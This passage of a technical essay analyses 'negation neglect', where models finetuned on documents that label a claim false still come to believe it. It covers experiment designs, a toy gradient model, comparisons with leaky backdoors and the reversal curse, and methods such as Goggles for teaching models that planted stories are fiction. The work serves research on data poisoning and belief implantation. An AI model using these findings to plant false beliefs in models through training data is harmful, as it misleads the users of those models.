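A better test would change one feature at a time and keep the rest of the text the same. Tian and Rizoiu did this for the bushfire posts, in which the inflated number and the word "arrests" had always appeared together. They wrote passages pairing each number, 24 or 183, with each legal description, charges or arrests. Models trained on the arrest wording asserted arson arrests in 58.3% of responses when the number was 24 and 66.7% when it was 183, while those trained on the charge wording never did. When 183 was in the training text, it appeared in 41.7% of responses, whichever description came with it. So the models learned the number and the accusation separately, which the original posts could not have shown.

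The same method would work for denials. Each document would contain a neutral passage, such as a profile of Sheeran that takes no position on the medal, with a slot for the sentences under test. Researchers would vary three features:

- The denial is local ("Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold") or distant ("That is false").
- The denial comes before or after the text it concerns.
- The document also states the claim as true, or it doesn't.

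A distant denial has to refer to a claim, so a document without the affirmative sentence would present the claim as a question: "Did Ed Sheeran win the 100m gold? The answer is no." A local denial can stand alone at the beginning or end of the passage. If the affirmative sentence is present, the local denial would be a separate sentence next to it, like an editor's note that contradicts the story below.

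At least three explanations lead to different predictions for this experiment. If the distance explanation is right, a model will learn a denial in the same sentence as the claim but not one in a separate sentence. If the affirmative-wording explanation is right, a model will learn any claim its training text states as true, even if the document denies it elsewhere.

The third explanation comes from a forum essay, *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, which treats negation neglect as a failure to learn conditional behaviour. The essay compares it to a leaky backdoor. Researchers create a backdoor by training a model to behave in some way only when a trigger, such as a password, is in the prompt. The backdoor is leaky if the model sometimes behaves that way without the trigger. Similarly, a model trained on labelled stories could learn to tell the story only after a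 warning, but it tells the story regardless. A local denial avoids the problem because the model can learn the sentence without a condition. The comparison also suggests a prediction about position, which the essay doesn't make. A model predicts text from left to right, so a warning that comes after the claim can't serve as a condition for producing it, and belief should be at least as high as when the warning comes first.

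The table gives the belief rates that a pure version of each explanation would predict.

| Denial | Position | Claim also stated as true? | Distance | Affirmative wording | Failed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | Before | Yes | High | High | High |
| Distant | After | Yes | High | High | Higher still |
| Local | Before | Yes | Low | High | High |
| Local | After | Yes | Low | High | Higher still |
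| Distant | Before | No | Slightly raised | Low | Low |
| Distant | After | No | Slightly raised | Low | Low |
| Local | Before | No | Low | Low | Low |
| Local | After | No | Low | Low | Low |

The "slightly raised" entries assume that the model loses the answer "no". It would then have read a question about Sheeran's medal many times, which is weaker evidence than reading that he won it. The pink elephant effect would add a little to every row, mainly in the fill-in-the-blank answers, so researchers would need to report each question type separately.

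Existing studies cover only part of this table. The disclaimers that Slocum and colleagues tested belong in the first row. The main experiment by Mayne and colleagues put denials both before and after the story, so it can't separate the first two rows. Their local documents belong in the last two rows. No study appears to have tested a warning placed only after the claim, or a distant denial with no affirmative sentence.

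The most informative rows combine a local denial with the claim stated as true, because the distance explanation predicts low belief there and both of its rivals predict high belief. The mixed documents come closest to this combination, and their near-zero belief rate favours the distance explanation, at least for egregious claims. But the denials and assertions were in separate documents, so a model could learn each denial without contradictory text around it. For plausible claims, the result from the longer disclaimer used by Slocum and colleagues is evidence against the distance explanation, but the disclaimer also restated the false story, so it isn't a clean example of a local denial either.

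The experiment would need several claims of varying plausibility and more than one training run for each. In the bushfire study, three runs on the false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 assertions of arson arrests out of 12, so a single run could easily have been misleading. Researchers should also measure the model's belief in each claim throughout training. Ivanov pointed out in a forum comment that training for fewer steps weakens negation neglect for documents with repeated negations. Two kinds of denial might therefore slow the growth of belief by very different amounts, even if they look equally useless at the end of training.

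Testing all eight rows on six claims, with three runs for each combination, would take 144 finetuning runs. This would be expensive on the largest models but much cheaper on a model the size of Qwen3-8B, in which Penman has already reproduced the effect. A team with a smaller budget could start with the two rows that put a local denial beside the affirmative sentence, and add a control without the denial.

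## What training rewards when a claim carries a denial

The position of a denial matters to training because it decides which words the model has to predict. Take a document that opens with a denial $u$, tells a story $c$ containing the claim, and closes with another denial $v$. Its loss is the sum of $-\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{earlier tokens})$ over the whole text, which splits into three parts:

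$$L = -\log p(u) \;-\; \log p(c \mid u) \;-\; \log p(v \mid u, c)$$

The middle part of the loss falls as the words of the story become more likely. The opening denial appears in it only as a condition, to the right of the bar. The denial can affect how the model predicts the story, but the story's words are still the targets, so training makes "Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold" more probable after "The following story is false." That prediction is correct, because the story does follow the denial in these documents. But the loss has no term for what happens later, when a user asks about the race in a prompt that contains no denial, and that is where the trouble occurs.

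A closing denial cannot affect the model's predictions of the story's words, because the model makes them before the denial appears. The denial adds only the last part of the loss, which the model reduces by learning to end such stories with a denial. This learning changes weights that the model also uses for the story, so it could affect belief indirectly, but it does not directly train the model to make the story's words less likely.

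With a local denial, the model is trained to predict the word "not". Training on "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold" raises the probability of "did not" after "Ed Sheeran". The probabilities of all continuations add up to one, so "won" tends to become less likely in the same place. If the model is later asked about the race and starts its answer with "Ed Sheeran", it has been trained directly to continue with the denial.

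A denial within the sentence has the same weakness as a distant one, on a smaller scale. In "Brennan Holloway is not a dentist", the model is trained to predict the word "dentist", and "not" is only part of the context for that prediction. This may be why the model that denied Holloway was a dentist in open-ended answers still wrote "dentist" in fill-in-the-blank questions. In an open-ended answer, the model writes the whole sentence and can include "not", but a prompt such as "Holloway works as a ___" is already past the point where "not" would go.

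Mayne and colleagues mention a short experiment, not included in their paper, that supports this focus on targets. They trained a model on conversations in which each assistant response was an entire document about the claim, and they computed the loss on the whole response. They also added a paragraph describing the claim to the user's message, but masked the loss on that paragraph. The model didn't come to believe the claim at all, probably because it could predict the claim in the response by copying from the user's message, so storing the claim in the weights would have reduced the loss very little.

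A typical distant denial doesn't contain the claim's details, so the model can't copy them from it. Given "The described achievement is untrue", for example, the model still has to predict who achieved what. The longer disclaimer that Slocum and colleagues tested did restate the false story, but unless they masked the restatement, the model had to learn to predict the claim in the disclaimer instead.

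### A toy model

A toy model shows how a claim learned only alongside a disclaimer could leak into answers without one. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies. Let $p$ be the probability that the model continues a sentence with the claim, and write its log-odds as

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + s + q\,x$$

Here $b$ is the starting value, and $x$ is 1 if a disclaimer is present and 0 if not. The shared term $s$ affects every context, while the disclaimer term $q$ counts only after a disclaimer. Both start at zero. Training reduces $-\log p$, and the derivatives are

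$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = -(1-p)\,x$$

Every training document has a disclaimer, so $x$ is always 1 and training changes the two terms equally. Nothing in the data favors either term.

Suppose training raises the claim's probability from 0.001 to 0.9. The log-odds rise by 9.1, from −6.9 to 2.2. If half of that rise goes to the shared term, the log-odds without a disclaimer end at about −2.4, a probability of 0.09. If nine tenths goes to the shared term, the probability without a disclaimer is 0.78.

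A difference in signal strength is enough to make the split uneven. If the model's internal signal for Sheeran is three times as strong as its signal for the disclaimer, the shared term gets nine times as much of the rise, because signal strength affects both how far training moves the weight and how much the weight then affects the output. A name in the same sentence could easily produce a stronger signal than a general remark several hundred tokens earlier.

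Further training makes the leak worse, even if the split stays the same:

| Probability of the claim after a disclaimer | Belief without one, half shared | Belief without one, nine tenths shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 24% | 97% |
| 0.999 | 50% | over 99% |

This fits Ivanov's observation that negation neglect is weaker after fewer training steps, at least for documents with repeated negations. The toy model also reproduces the effect of plausibility. A claim that starts at 0.1 instead of 0.001 needs only 4.4 units to reach 0.9. With an even split, its probability without a disclaimer ends at 50%, compared with 9% for the less plausible claim.

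The belief rates from the main experiment give a rough idea of the split. Positive documents raised belief from 2.5% to 92.4%, or about 6.2 units of log-odds, and negated documents raised it to 88.6%, or about 5.7 units. If the rise from positive documents was all shared, about 93% of the rise from negated documents was shared too. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because a belief rate is an average over questions and claims rather than the probability of one sentence, but it suggests that the toy model's natural default of an even split is far from the real result.

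Contrasting documents would limit the growth of the shared term. Suppose half of the corpus has no disclaimer and names the true winner where the other half names Sheeran. In the documents without a disclaimer, training lowers the claim's log-odds, which are just $b + s$. The effect is small at first because the model rarely predicts the claim without a disclaimer, so there is little error to correct. As it predicts the claim there more often, the errors grow and training lowers the log-odds more strongly. If the shared and disclaimer terms are equally strong, belief without a disclaimer peaks at around 7% and then declines, while the fit to the documents with a disclaimer comes to depend on the disclaimer term instead. If the shared term is much stronger, belief rises further before it declines.

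Researchers who build backdoors usually train on contrasting examples that contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour. *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* proposes using such examples in inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for an unwanted behaviour during training and removes the instruction afterwards. The essay also notes that clean tests of how much the contrasting examples help are hard to find.

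### Belief returns when the contrast stops

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model can fit the labelled documents without believing the claim, and whether it stays that way. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

In the first phase, the researchers finetuned the model on documents with repeated negations, together with 150 open-ended questions about the claim, each with ten answers from the original model. The original model had never encountered the story, so its answers either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. Training on these answers pulled the model back towards its original behaviour in conversation, while the documents taught it to write about the eruption. In the second phase, the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone.

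In the first phase, the model learned to reject the claim in conversation, and its loss on documents it hadn't trained on fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same loss that ordinary finetuning reached without the questions. So rejecting the claim didn't noticeably hurt the model's ability to predict the documents. If the losses are per-token averages in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 14% to 33% in both cases.

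In the second phase, belief in the claims rose quickly. It rose most for the most plausible claims, which also show the strongest negation neglect.

The toy model predicts a slow leak in the second phase. Suppose the first phase ends with belief in the claim at 99% after a disclaimer and 0.1% without one. Under plain gradient descent, only the 1% error on the labelled documents drives further change, and the updates shrink as that error does. If half of the change goes to the shared term, raising belief without a disclaimer to 50% would take nearly a million times as much training as raising it to 99% after a disclaimer did. If nine tenths goes to the shared term, it would take about 2,000 times as much.

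Several features of real training could explain the difference. The toy model has only one sentence to learn and has nearly learned it. At a loss of 1.12, the real model still makes many errors on every document, so training continues to change its weights substantially. Many of the words it is still learning to predict concern the consequences of the eruption, and learning any of them could also bring back the belief.

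The optimiser may also speed up the return. Finetuning usually uses Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a small but steady gradient can still move a weight quickly. The toy calculation uses plain gradient descent, in which a small gradient produces only a small step.

The two losses may not be exactly equal either. Both round to 1.12, so they could differ by almost 0.01 per token. Documents with repeated negations average 1,684 tokens, so the difference could be nearly 17 per document, whereas raising the claim's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 reduces the loss on that one prediction by only 6.8. The believing model could therefore be noticeably better at predicting whole documents even though the losses match to two decimal places. If so, the second phase was ordinary learning that could still reduce the loss. Reporting the loss to four decimals,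 separately for the denials, the claim and the surrounding details, would help to settle this.

### What "inductive bias" explains

Mayne and colleagues attribute the result to an inductive bias towards representing the claim as true. An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to arrive at one solution when several fit the training data about equally well. Their experiment shows that training can, with help, reach a solution in which the model denies the claim, and that ordinary finetuning then moves away from it. The model therefore doesn't have to believe the claim to write the documents well.

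The experiment doesn't explain why the model is biased towards believing the claim. Saying that it has "an inductive bias towards treating the claim as true" almost repeats the finding that it learns the claim as true. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is partial and leave the origin of the bias to future work.

The leak may come from a training preference for small weights. In the toy model, splitting the rise evenly uses two terms of about 4.55 each, and their squares add up to 41. Putting the whole rise into the disclaimer term gives a square of 83. A training method that penalises large weights would therefore favour the even split, which lets the claim leak. But an even split produces a belief of only 9%, so this penalty alone can't explain the much higher rates in the experiments.

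Believing the claim may also make the rest of the documents easier to predict. A model that treats Sheeran as an Olympic champion can use that one fact to predict his training facility, his interviews and the arguments about his spending. A model that treats the story as false needs the same information plus a record that none of it happened, and it must keep the two connected. Pretraining may add to the bias, because most plain statements in text are sincere. The model may also use overlapping internal features for a claim and for the same claim under a label. None of these explanations is established, and the two-phase experiment would look the same under any of them.

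### The comparison with the reversal curse

One commenter under the post compared negation neglect to the reversal curse, an older example of finetuning that fails to teach an obvious consequence of the training text. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, always keeping the name and description in the same order, and then asked questions in both directions.

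The largest GPT-3 model could answer only in the direction it had trained on. When the description came before the name in training, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that started from the description. When the name came first, it never gave the right name for such questions. The correct name was no more probable than a random one, so the model had no partial knowledge of the reversed fact. Models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

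Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the loss. Training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B from A. It would make sense for the update to also store something about A in the model's representation of B, but the loss on that sentence doesn't depend on predicting A from B. The same reasoning applies to a story labelled as false. The loss depends on predicting the story when the denial comes before it, not on answering questions about the story when the denial is absent.

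In a later experiment on the same celebrity data, Lampinen and Chaudhry found near-perfect accuracy on reversed questions when the whole dataset was in the prompt, and near-zero accuracy after finetuning. The finetuned model always preferred names that had been targets in training, whatever the question said. Models likewise learn the targets and disregard the context when a denial is far from the claim.

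A model with the reversal curse lacks a fact that it should have inferred, while a model with negation neglect has learned a falsehood. In the reversal curse, what the model learned doesn't carry over to the reversed question. In negation neglect, it carries over too readily, from labelled documents to questions without a label. Overly narrow generalisation from finetuning therefore can't explain both failures.

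For the reversal curse, the idea of an inductive bias has a precise mathematical form. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analysed a one-layer model in which the score for each answer is a sum of a contribution from the person and a contribution from the relation, much like the two terms in the toy model. Many weight matrices $W$ fit the training facts. Under their assumptions, gradient descent heads towards a solution of

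$$\min_W \|W\|_* \quad \text{such that each correct answer outscores every other by at least } 1$$

where $\|W\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size. If the training data contain only forward facts, the solution gives every candidate the same score on the reversed question. This is the reversal curse, derived from the preference for small matrices.

Ma and colleagues then added statements that contain no new facts, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". In the one-layer model, these change the smallest solution so that the correct reversed answer ranks first. In a real model with one billion weights, that wording failed, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" raised accuracy on reversed questions about 100 invented couples from zero to nearly 50%. Results also depended heavily on details unrelated to logic, such as the length of the names. Accuracy was close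 to 100% when each name was one token long and about 10% when it was three.

So training text that adds no information about the world can change which solution a model learns. The 150 questions about Vesuvius had a similar effect, and they added no information either, because their answers came from the model itself. Removing those questions brought back the belief in the eruption, but Ma and colleagues kept their extra statements in the data throughout. Continuing to train their model on the forward facts alone would show whether it then loses its ability to reverse facts.

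The reversal curse also depends on the training objective. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) concerns models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. Such a model could use a denial at the end of a story when predicting the story's words. That may not prevent negation neglect, though, because ordinary models learn the claim even when the denial comes first, and either objective would still train the model to predict the claim's words.

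### Other explanations

Penman suggests the simplest rival explanation, that the story may outweigh the disclaimer in the loss because it has many more tokens. But belief in the claim hardly changes even when repeated negations surround every mention of it, which is strong evidence against this explanation. Local denials also work with only a word or two of negation per sentence. Token counts can mislead too, because a model soon learns to predict stock phrases about falsity, and after that they contribute little to training however often they appear.

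Narrow training data are a more promising explanation. One forum commenter pointed out that in pretraining, a model that raised the probability of Sheeran's victory in every context would do worse on accurate reports of the race, so training would force it to distinguish those contexts from ones where the false claim appears. In SDF, every document about the race names the same false winner. The argument for contrasting documents rests on the same reasoning, which fits the drop in belief to 39.9% when Mayne and colleagues added corrections.

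Varied training text alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model treat a denied claim as false. Penman mixed the Sheeran documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, and at the end of training Qwen3-8B treated the claim as false in only 22% of its answers, whether or not the documents contained denials. For the claim about Holloway, the figure was 0% with denials and 30% without, though the 30% has a wide margin of error. Ordinary text seldom mentions who won the 100m and never mentions Holloway, so training on it doesn't reward the model for confining either claim to labelled documents.

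The learning rate could matter too. Some researchers think that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning when steps are small and the data is well mixed, and finetuning may take steps too large for this to hold. Penman's long runs used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a standard value for LoRA. Shorter runs of 20 steps used a rate ten times higher, on 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. After training on documents with denials, models treated the content as false in 1% of answers about the novelists and 12% about the other subjects, compared with 1% and 7% without denials. The effect therefore isn't confined to one setting, but neither experiment used the small steps and diverse data of pretraining.

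In the toy model, a lower learning rate slows all learning without changing the split between the two terms. Halving the rate for the same number of steps could therefore reduce belief just because the model had learned less of everything. A fair comparison would train the models until they predicted the documents equally well, then measure belief.

LoRA is another possible cause, since a small add-on might change what a model says without properly revising what it knows. Mayne and colleagues found that varying the rank made little difference, and Penman saw the effect at rank 16, but neither tested full finetuning. The reversal curse doesn't depend on LoRA, because Berglund and colleagues found it when they trained all the weights of a seven-billion-weight Llama model. They also cite work that found it in models trained from scratch. If the two failures share a cause, full finetuning is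 unlikely to remove negation neglect, but that is an untested guess.

The last possibility is that the model is responding rationally to a suspiciously fervent denial. People rarely deny something that nobody believes, so a denial can be evidence that people are repeating the claim, and sometimes that it is true.

The size of the effect doesn't rule this out. Going from 2.5% to 88.6% multiplies the odds by about 300, which seems far more than one suspicious denial could justify, but the corpus has around 10,000 documents. If a reader treated them as independent, each would need to be only about 1.0006 times as likely to exist if the claim were true as if it were false. A sensible reader wouldn't treat thousands of similar warnings as independent evidence, but a training procedure that updates on them a few at a time might do something similar.

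This explanation still can't account for the gap between local and distant denials, because the same suspicion applies to both. If anything, the suspicion should be stronger for the documents with local denials, because they treat the claim as a myth and so imply that some people believe it. Yet those documents produced almost no belief.

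## Training changes that make a model heed a label

A model can learn to discount text that carries a particular mark if earlier training has shown that such text is unreliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024), first released in 2023, demonstrated this well before anyone had named negation neglect. The marks were random strings, so anything the model learned about them had to come from finetuning.

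### Tags for good and bad definitions

The researchers took 4,000 famous people and gave most of them an alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each definition was a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag. The training data also contained questions and answers that used the alias instead of the name, such as "What did xyz do? Queen." Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model never had a definition in context when it learned an answer.

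One tag always came with accurate definitions, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of her. The other tag always came with wrong definitions, such as one linking the alias abc to Socrates when the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.

The researchers finetuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages. The first stage used both definitions and questions. The second used only definitions, some with each tag, for new aliases and new people. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition. The model answered correctly more often when an alias's definition carried the reliable tag.

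The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but the reliable ones had more influence on its answers. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary training produces it, rather than an algorithm designed to do so.

Their main explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which training on an example would change the weights. If the gradients for a definition and for a question about the same alias point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. During the first stage, this alignment helps when the definition is accurate and hurts when it is wrong. Training may therefore lead to weights at which reliable definitions are better aligned with their questions. To check, the researchers measured the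 cosine similarity

$$\rho = \frac{g_{\text{def}} \cdot g_{\text{question}}}{\|g_{\text{def}}\| \, \|g_{\text{question}}\|}$$

before the second stage began, and found that it was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. They don't know what causes the alignment.

The model probably learned less from the unreliable definitions, rather than storing each definition's tag and using it when answering. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recover the tag from the model's activations while it answered questions, and with the usual word order, the classifiers failed. Ideally, a label on a false story would lead the model to learn both the story and that it is false, as a well-informed reader does.

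*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as the model inferring that a source is reliable because that would explain why other training data agree with it. But nothing else in the finetuning data shows that the denials in the documents about Sheeran's medal are right.

### How far the effect goes

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant". The gap between the tags was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias than when they asked about facts such as occupation. In the first stage, wrong definitions made the model's answers slightly worse than having no definition, even though the training data contained five correct answers about each alias.

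A tag that was usually right could also mislead the model. When the researchers made the tags 95% reliable, the model absorbed wrong definitions that carried the good tag more than accurate definitions that carried the bad one, relying more on the tag than on the answers it had trained on.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in GPT-3, reported in *Taken out of context*. They invented 60 chatbots and wrote two conflicting descriptions of each, one attributed to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the two sources. When TechNews was always right, the model repeated the TechNews description for 98% of the remaining chatbots. When TechNews was right three quarters of the time, the figure was 92%, and when the sources were equally reliable, it was 60%.

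GPT-3 is far larger than Pythia 2.8B, and implicit meta-learning tends to be stronger in larger models. GPT-3's task was also easier in one respect, because every chatbot had a rival description that the model could give instead, just as a correction that names the real winner gives it another answer. But GPT-3 only had to recall a description. When the researchers asked it to act on the more reliable one, their early results were inconclusive.

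In the Pythia experiments, the tags worked when the person's name came last, whether the tag came before or after the alias. When the name came before the alias, the tags made no difference, and the model did very badly when asked who an alias referred to. This is another example of the reversal curse, because training on "Cleopatra xyz" teaches the model to predict the alias from the name, but the question gives the alias and asks for the name.

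The order alias, name, tag is the most relevant to denials because the tag follows the claim, like a warning at the end of a story. In this order, the tags had no detectable effect when the researchers asked who an alias referred to, and a weaker effect than usual on questions like those in training. This result supports the argument that a closing denial does little to change what a model learns from the text before it, although a random tag is not a denial in words.

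The researchers could not explain one result. The second stage included definitions with a third tag that was new to the model. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. If the first stage had only taught it to trust one tag and distrust the other, its performance on the new tag should have fallen between the two. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The model did worst with the unreliable tag, which is the result that matters for labelling falsehoods.

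The researchers also skipped the first stage and replaced the random strings with tags that already had a meaning, "is" and "is not". The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" ones when tested on who an alias referred to, but not when tested on attributes such as the country where the person lived. So, at least in a model this small, even a plainly worded denial affected answers to the direct question but not to questions about what followed from it.

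### Teaching a model what denials mean

Mayne and colleagues tried to apply the same principle to denials in ordinary language by training on labelled stories along with documents that plainly describe the same claims as false. Their small-scale attempt had mixed to negative results.

The number of examples may explain the difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed the model about 1,000 aliases for each tag, with five training questions about each alias. The main experiment on negation neglect used six claims. If the attempt to teach the label used similarly few, the model may have had too little evidence that the label applied to anything beyond those claims.

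The tags were also easier for a model to apply. Each tag stood within a word or two of the name it affected, and each definition was one short line, whereas the false claims about Sheeran run through thousands of long, mutually consistent documents. With that many documents, a small meta-learning effect could exist without visibly changing the final belief rate. Measuring belief after a few hundred documents would be a better way to detect it.

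Pretraining could supply many more examples, and some developers already label pretraining text for other reasons. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes adding a line of metadata before each pretraining text that gives its content type, language, domain and source. At first, the model was trained to predict both the metadata and the text. Later, the developers masked the loss on the metadata because they hypothesized that the model had already learned to use it. They added the metadata to make training more efficient, and it doesn't indicate which sources are accurate. But their method shows that labelling text throughout pretraining is practical, and a developer could add a reliability rating to the same line.

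To test whether such ratings affect what a model believes, a developer would need to include some claims only in low-rated text and compare the model's belief in them with its belief in similar claims from high-rated text. Training a second model with shuffled ratings would show how much of any difference came from the ratings.

### Describing the claim in the prompt

A cruder method can prevent belief without teaching the model anything about labels. In the unpublished experiment by Mayne and colleagues, putting a masked description of the claim in the user's message kept the model from believing it at all.

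Masking alone cannot explain why a model heeds a label, because Slocum and colleagues masked the marker at the start of their synthetic documents and their models still believed the claims. A description alone may not be enough either, since their longer disclaimer restated the false story and did not stop the models from believing plausible claims. Researchers could test masking and description separately on the same documents.

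Even if the result holds up, the method still requires someone to identify the false claims in every document before training. A short description of those claims will leave out details, such as Sheeran's £4 million training facility, which the model could still learn. The model may also learn nothing about the story. That would be fine for most purposes, but users couldn't then find out from the model that a rumour about Sheeran's medal is a known hoax.

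### Goggles: editing the weight updates

Penman developed a method, released in July 2026, that aims to teach a model both a story and the fact that it is fiction. The training documents contain no denials. A separate module, called Goggles, alters the weight changes that the documents cause, so that the model learns their content as fiction.

In ordinary finetuning, a backward pass computes the gradient of the loss, and an optimiser uses it to change the weights. Goggles works between the backward pass and the optimiser. Penman finetunes with LoRA and attaches a small network called an editor to each of its add-ons. For every token, the editor reads three signals:

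- the activations entering the add-on, which reflect the document's text up to that token
- the gradient arriving at the add-on's output, which indicates what training is about to change
- the add-on's current output, which reflects what it has learned so far

The editor uses these to compute a correction for each token, then averages the corrections over the document. If $\phi$ stands for the weights of the add-on, $g_k$ for the ordinary gradient at step $k$ and $\hat r_k$ for the editor's correction, the update is

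$$\phi_k = \text{Adam}(\phi_{k-1},\; g_k + \hat r_k)$$

where Adam is the optimiser. The editors do nothing except during training. Afterwards, the add-on works like any other, and the developer can merge it into the model.

The editors have to learn which corrections make a model treat a document as fiction. Their training relies on a teacher, which is the original model with the false story, a statement that it is fictional, and the corresponding real fact added to its prompt. Penman instructs the teacher to answer questions as if from memory. When asked about an invented material called Crysolene-7, for example, the teacher gives the material's reported strength but adds that neither the material nor its inventor exists. This approach relies on models' ability to handle labels well in context.

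Training the editors then involves two loops, one inside the other:

1. In the inner loop, a fresh add-on trains on unlabelled documents about one subject, with the editors correcting its gradients. The model with this add-on is the student.
2. Penman compares the student's answers to questions about the subject with the teacher's. The student sees only the question, with no document and no label.
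3. In the outer loop, the training procedure works backwards through the student's weight updates to find how different corrections would have brought its answers closer to the teacher's. It adjusts the editors accordingly and starts again.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in the teacher's answer, it is

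$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}) = \sum_w p_{\text{student}}(w) \log \frac{p_{\text{student}}(w)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(w)}$$

where $w$ ranges over possible next tokens. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and large if the student favours a token that the teacher considers very unlikely. A second term of the same kind covers unrelated questions, on which the student should match the original model. Without it, the editors could succeed by making the student call everything fictional.

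Working backwards through a whole inner run would take too much memory, so Penman replays only two three-step windows from every 20 steps. The inner runs start at 20 steps and gradually lengthen to a maximum of 300. When Penman let them grow to about 360 steps or more, the editors' training became unstable.

The training data included roughly 40,000 documents on about 4,000 invented subjects, and also covered four of the six claims from Mayne and colleagues. Penman kept the other two, Sheeran's medal and Holloway's job as a dentist, for testing.

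### What Goggles achieved

Penman tested Goggles on Qwen3-8B with those two claims and two further sets of subjects that the editors had not seen: 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects of mixed kinds. The table gives the share of answers that treated the false content as false, so higher is better.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
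| Negated documents | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The first two rows show negation neglect in a smaller model, replicating the earlier finding. Averaged over the four sets, models trained on negated documents treated the content as false in 9% of answers, compared with 88% for models trained on positive documents through Goggles. (Penman's abstract gives about 91%, slightly more than these figures support.) Penman counted incoherent answers separately, so subtracting these percentages from 100 does not give the belief rates.

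In-context distillation is an older technique that trains a model without a label (the student) to imitate the same model with one (the teacher). Penman trained the student on the false documents and, in the same run, trained it to match the teacher's answers to a set of questions about the claim. This did as well as Goggles on the Sheeran claim and better on the dentist claim.

Distillation therefore looks like the better choice for someone with a handful of known falsehoods. It needs new questions and teacher answers for each subject, so Penman didn't run it on the other two sets, which would have taken about 1,000 questions for 74 subjects. But a language model can write the questions, and researchers who use SDF already generate thousands of documents for a single claim. Goggles becomes more attractive when a developer has many false documents and doesn't want to write questions about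 each one.

Goggles can also teach a more specific label. Penman trained a second version with a teacher that attributed the documents to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described them as a test of whether models absorb planted falsehoods. Models trained through this version rejected the content in 90 to 99% of answers. They cited Redwood in 79% of their rejections of the dentist claim but never in answers to neutral questions, so they weren't repeating the attribution everywhere.

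The Redwood version also shows that the method teaches a model whatever status the trainer assigns to the documents. Redwood didn't plant the Sheeran documents, yet the model learned to say that Redwood had. The procedure doesn't check whether a document is false, so training on accurate documents through Goggles would presumably make a model dismiss them as fiction.

### Side effects and limits

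Scores on two general benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GPQA, stayed within the margin of error. Penman also asked about true facts close to the invented ones and found that answers changed little more than after ordinary finetuning. The Redwood version caused slightly more change, all of it on questions about whether something was real.

The largest singular value of an add-on's weight update, which measures the update's strength in its strongest direction, averaged 43 with Goggles and 3.5 without. About 99% of the update's energy lay in that one direction. The model may therefore learn both the status of each story and a broad tendency to call unfamiliar things fictional. When Penman capped the largest value at 3.35, the model still rejected the content in 98% of answers about Sheeran and 78% of those about the dentist, so the method doesn't depend on such extreme updates. But the capped model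 could still have the broad tendency. Questions about real but obscure dentists and novelists could test for this.

Penman reports that the learned status persists when further finetuning pushes the model towards the claim. The model kept rejecting the claims throughout 656 training steps, more than twice the length of any inner run used to train the editors. However, Goggles stayed on for all the false documents in those runs. In a harder test, Mayne and colleagues removed the constraint and kept training on the documents, and belief in the claims returned. Penman didn't report a test in which training continues after the editors are switched off, and it is also unknown whether the effect of in-context distillation would survive such a test.

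Another weakness, Penman warns, is that the label may not work if the learning rate is lower than the one used to train the editors. Yet it still worked in the long runs on Sheeran and the dentist, which used a rate ten times lower. The number of steps may explain this. With Adam, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. This limit is $20 \times 5 \times 10^{-4} = 0.01$ for the 20-step runs and about 0.016 for the long runs, even counting only the half of the steps spent on false documents. A low rate may therefore be a problem mainly in short runs, but Penman didn't test different rates systematically.

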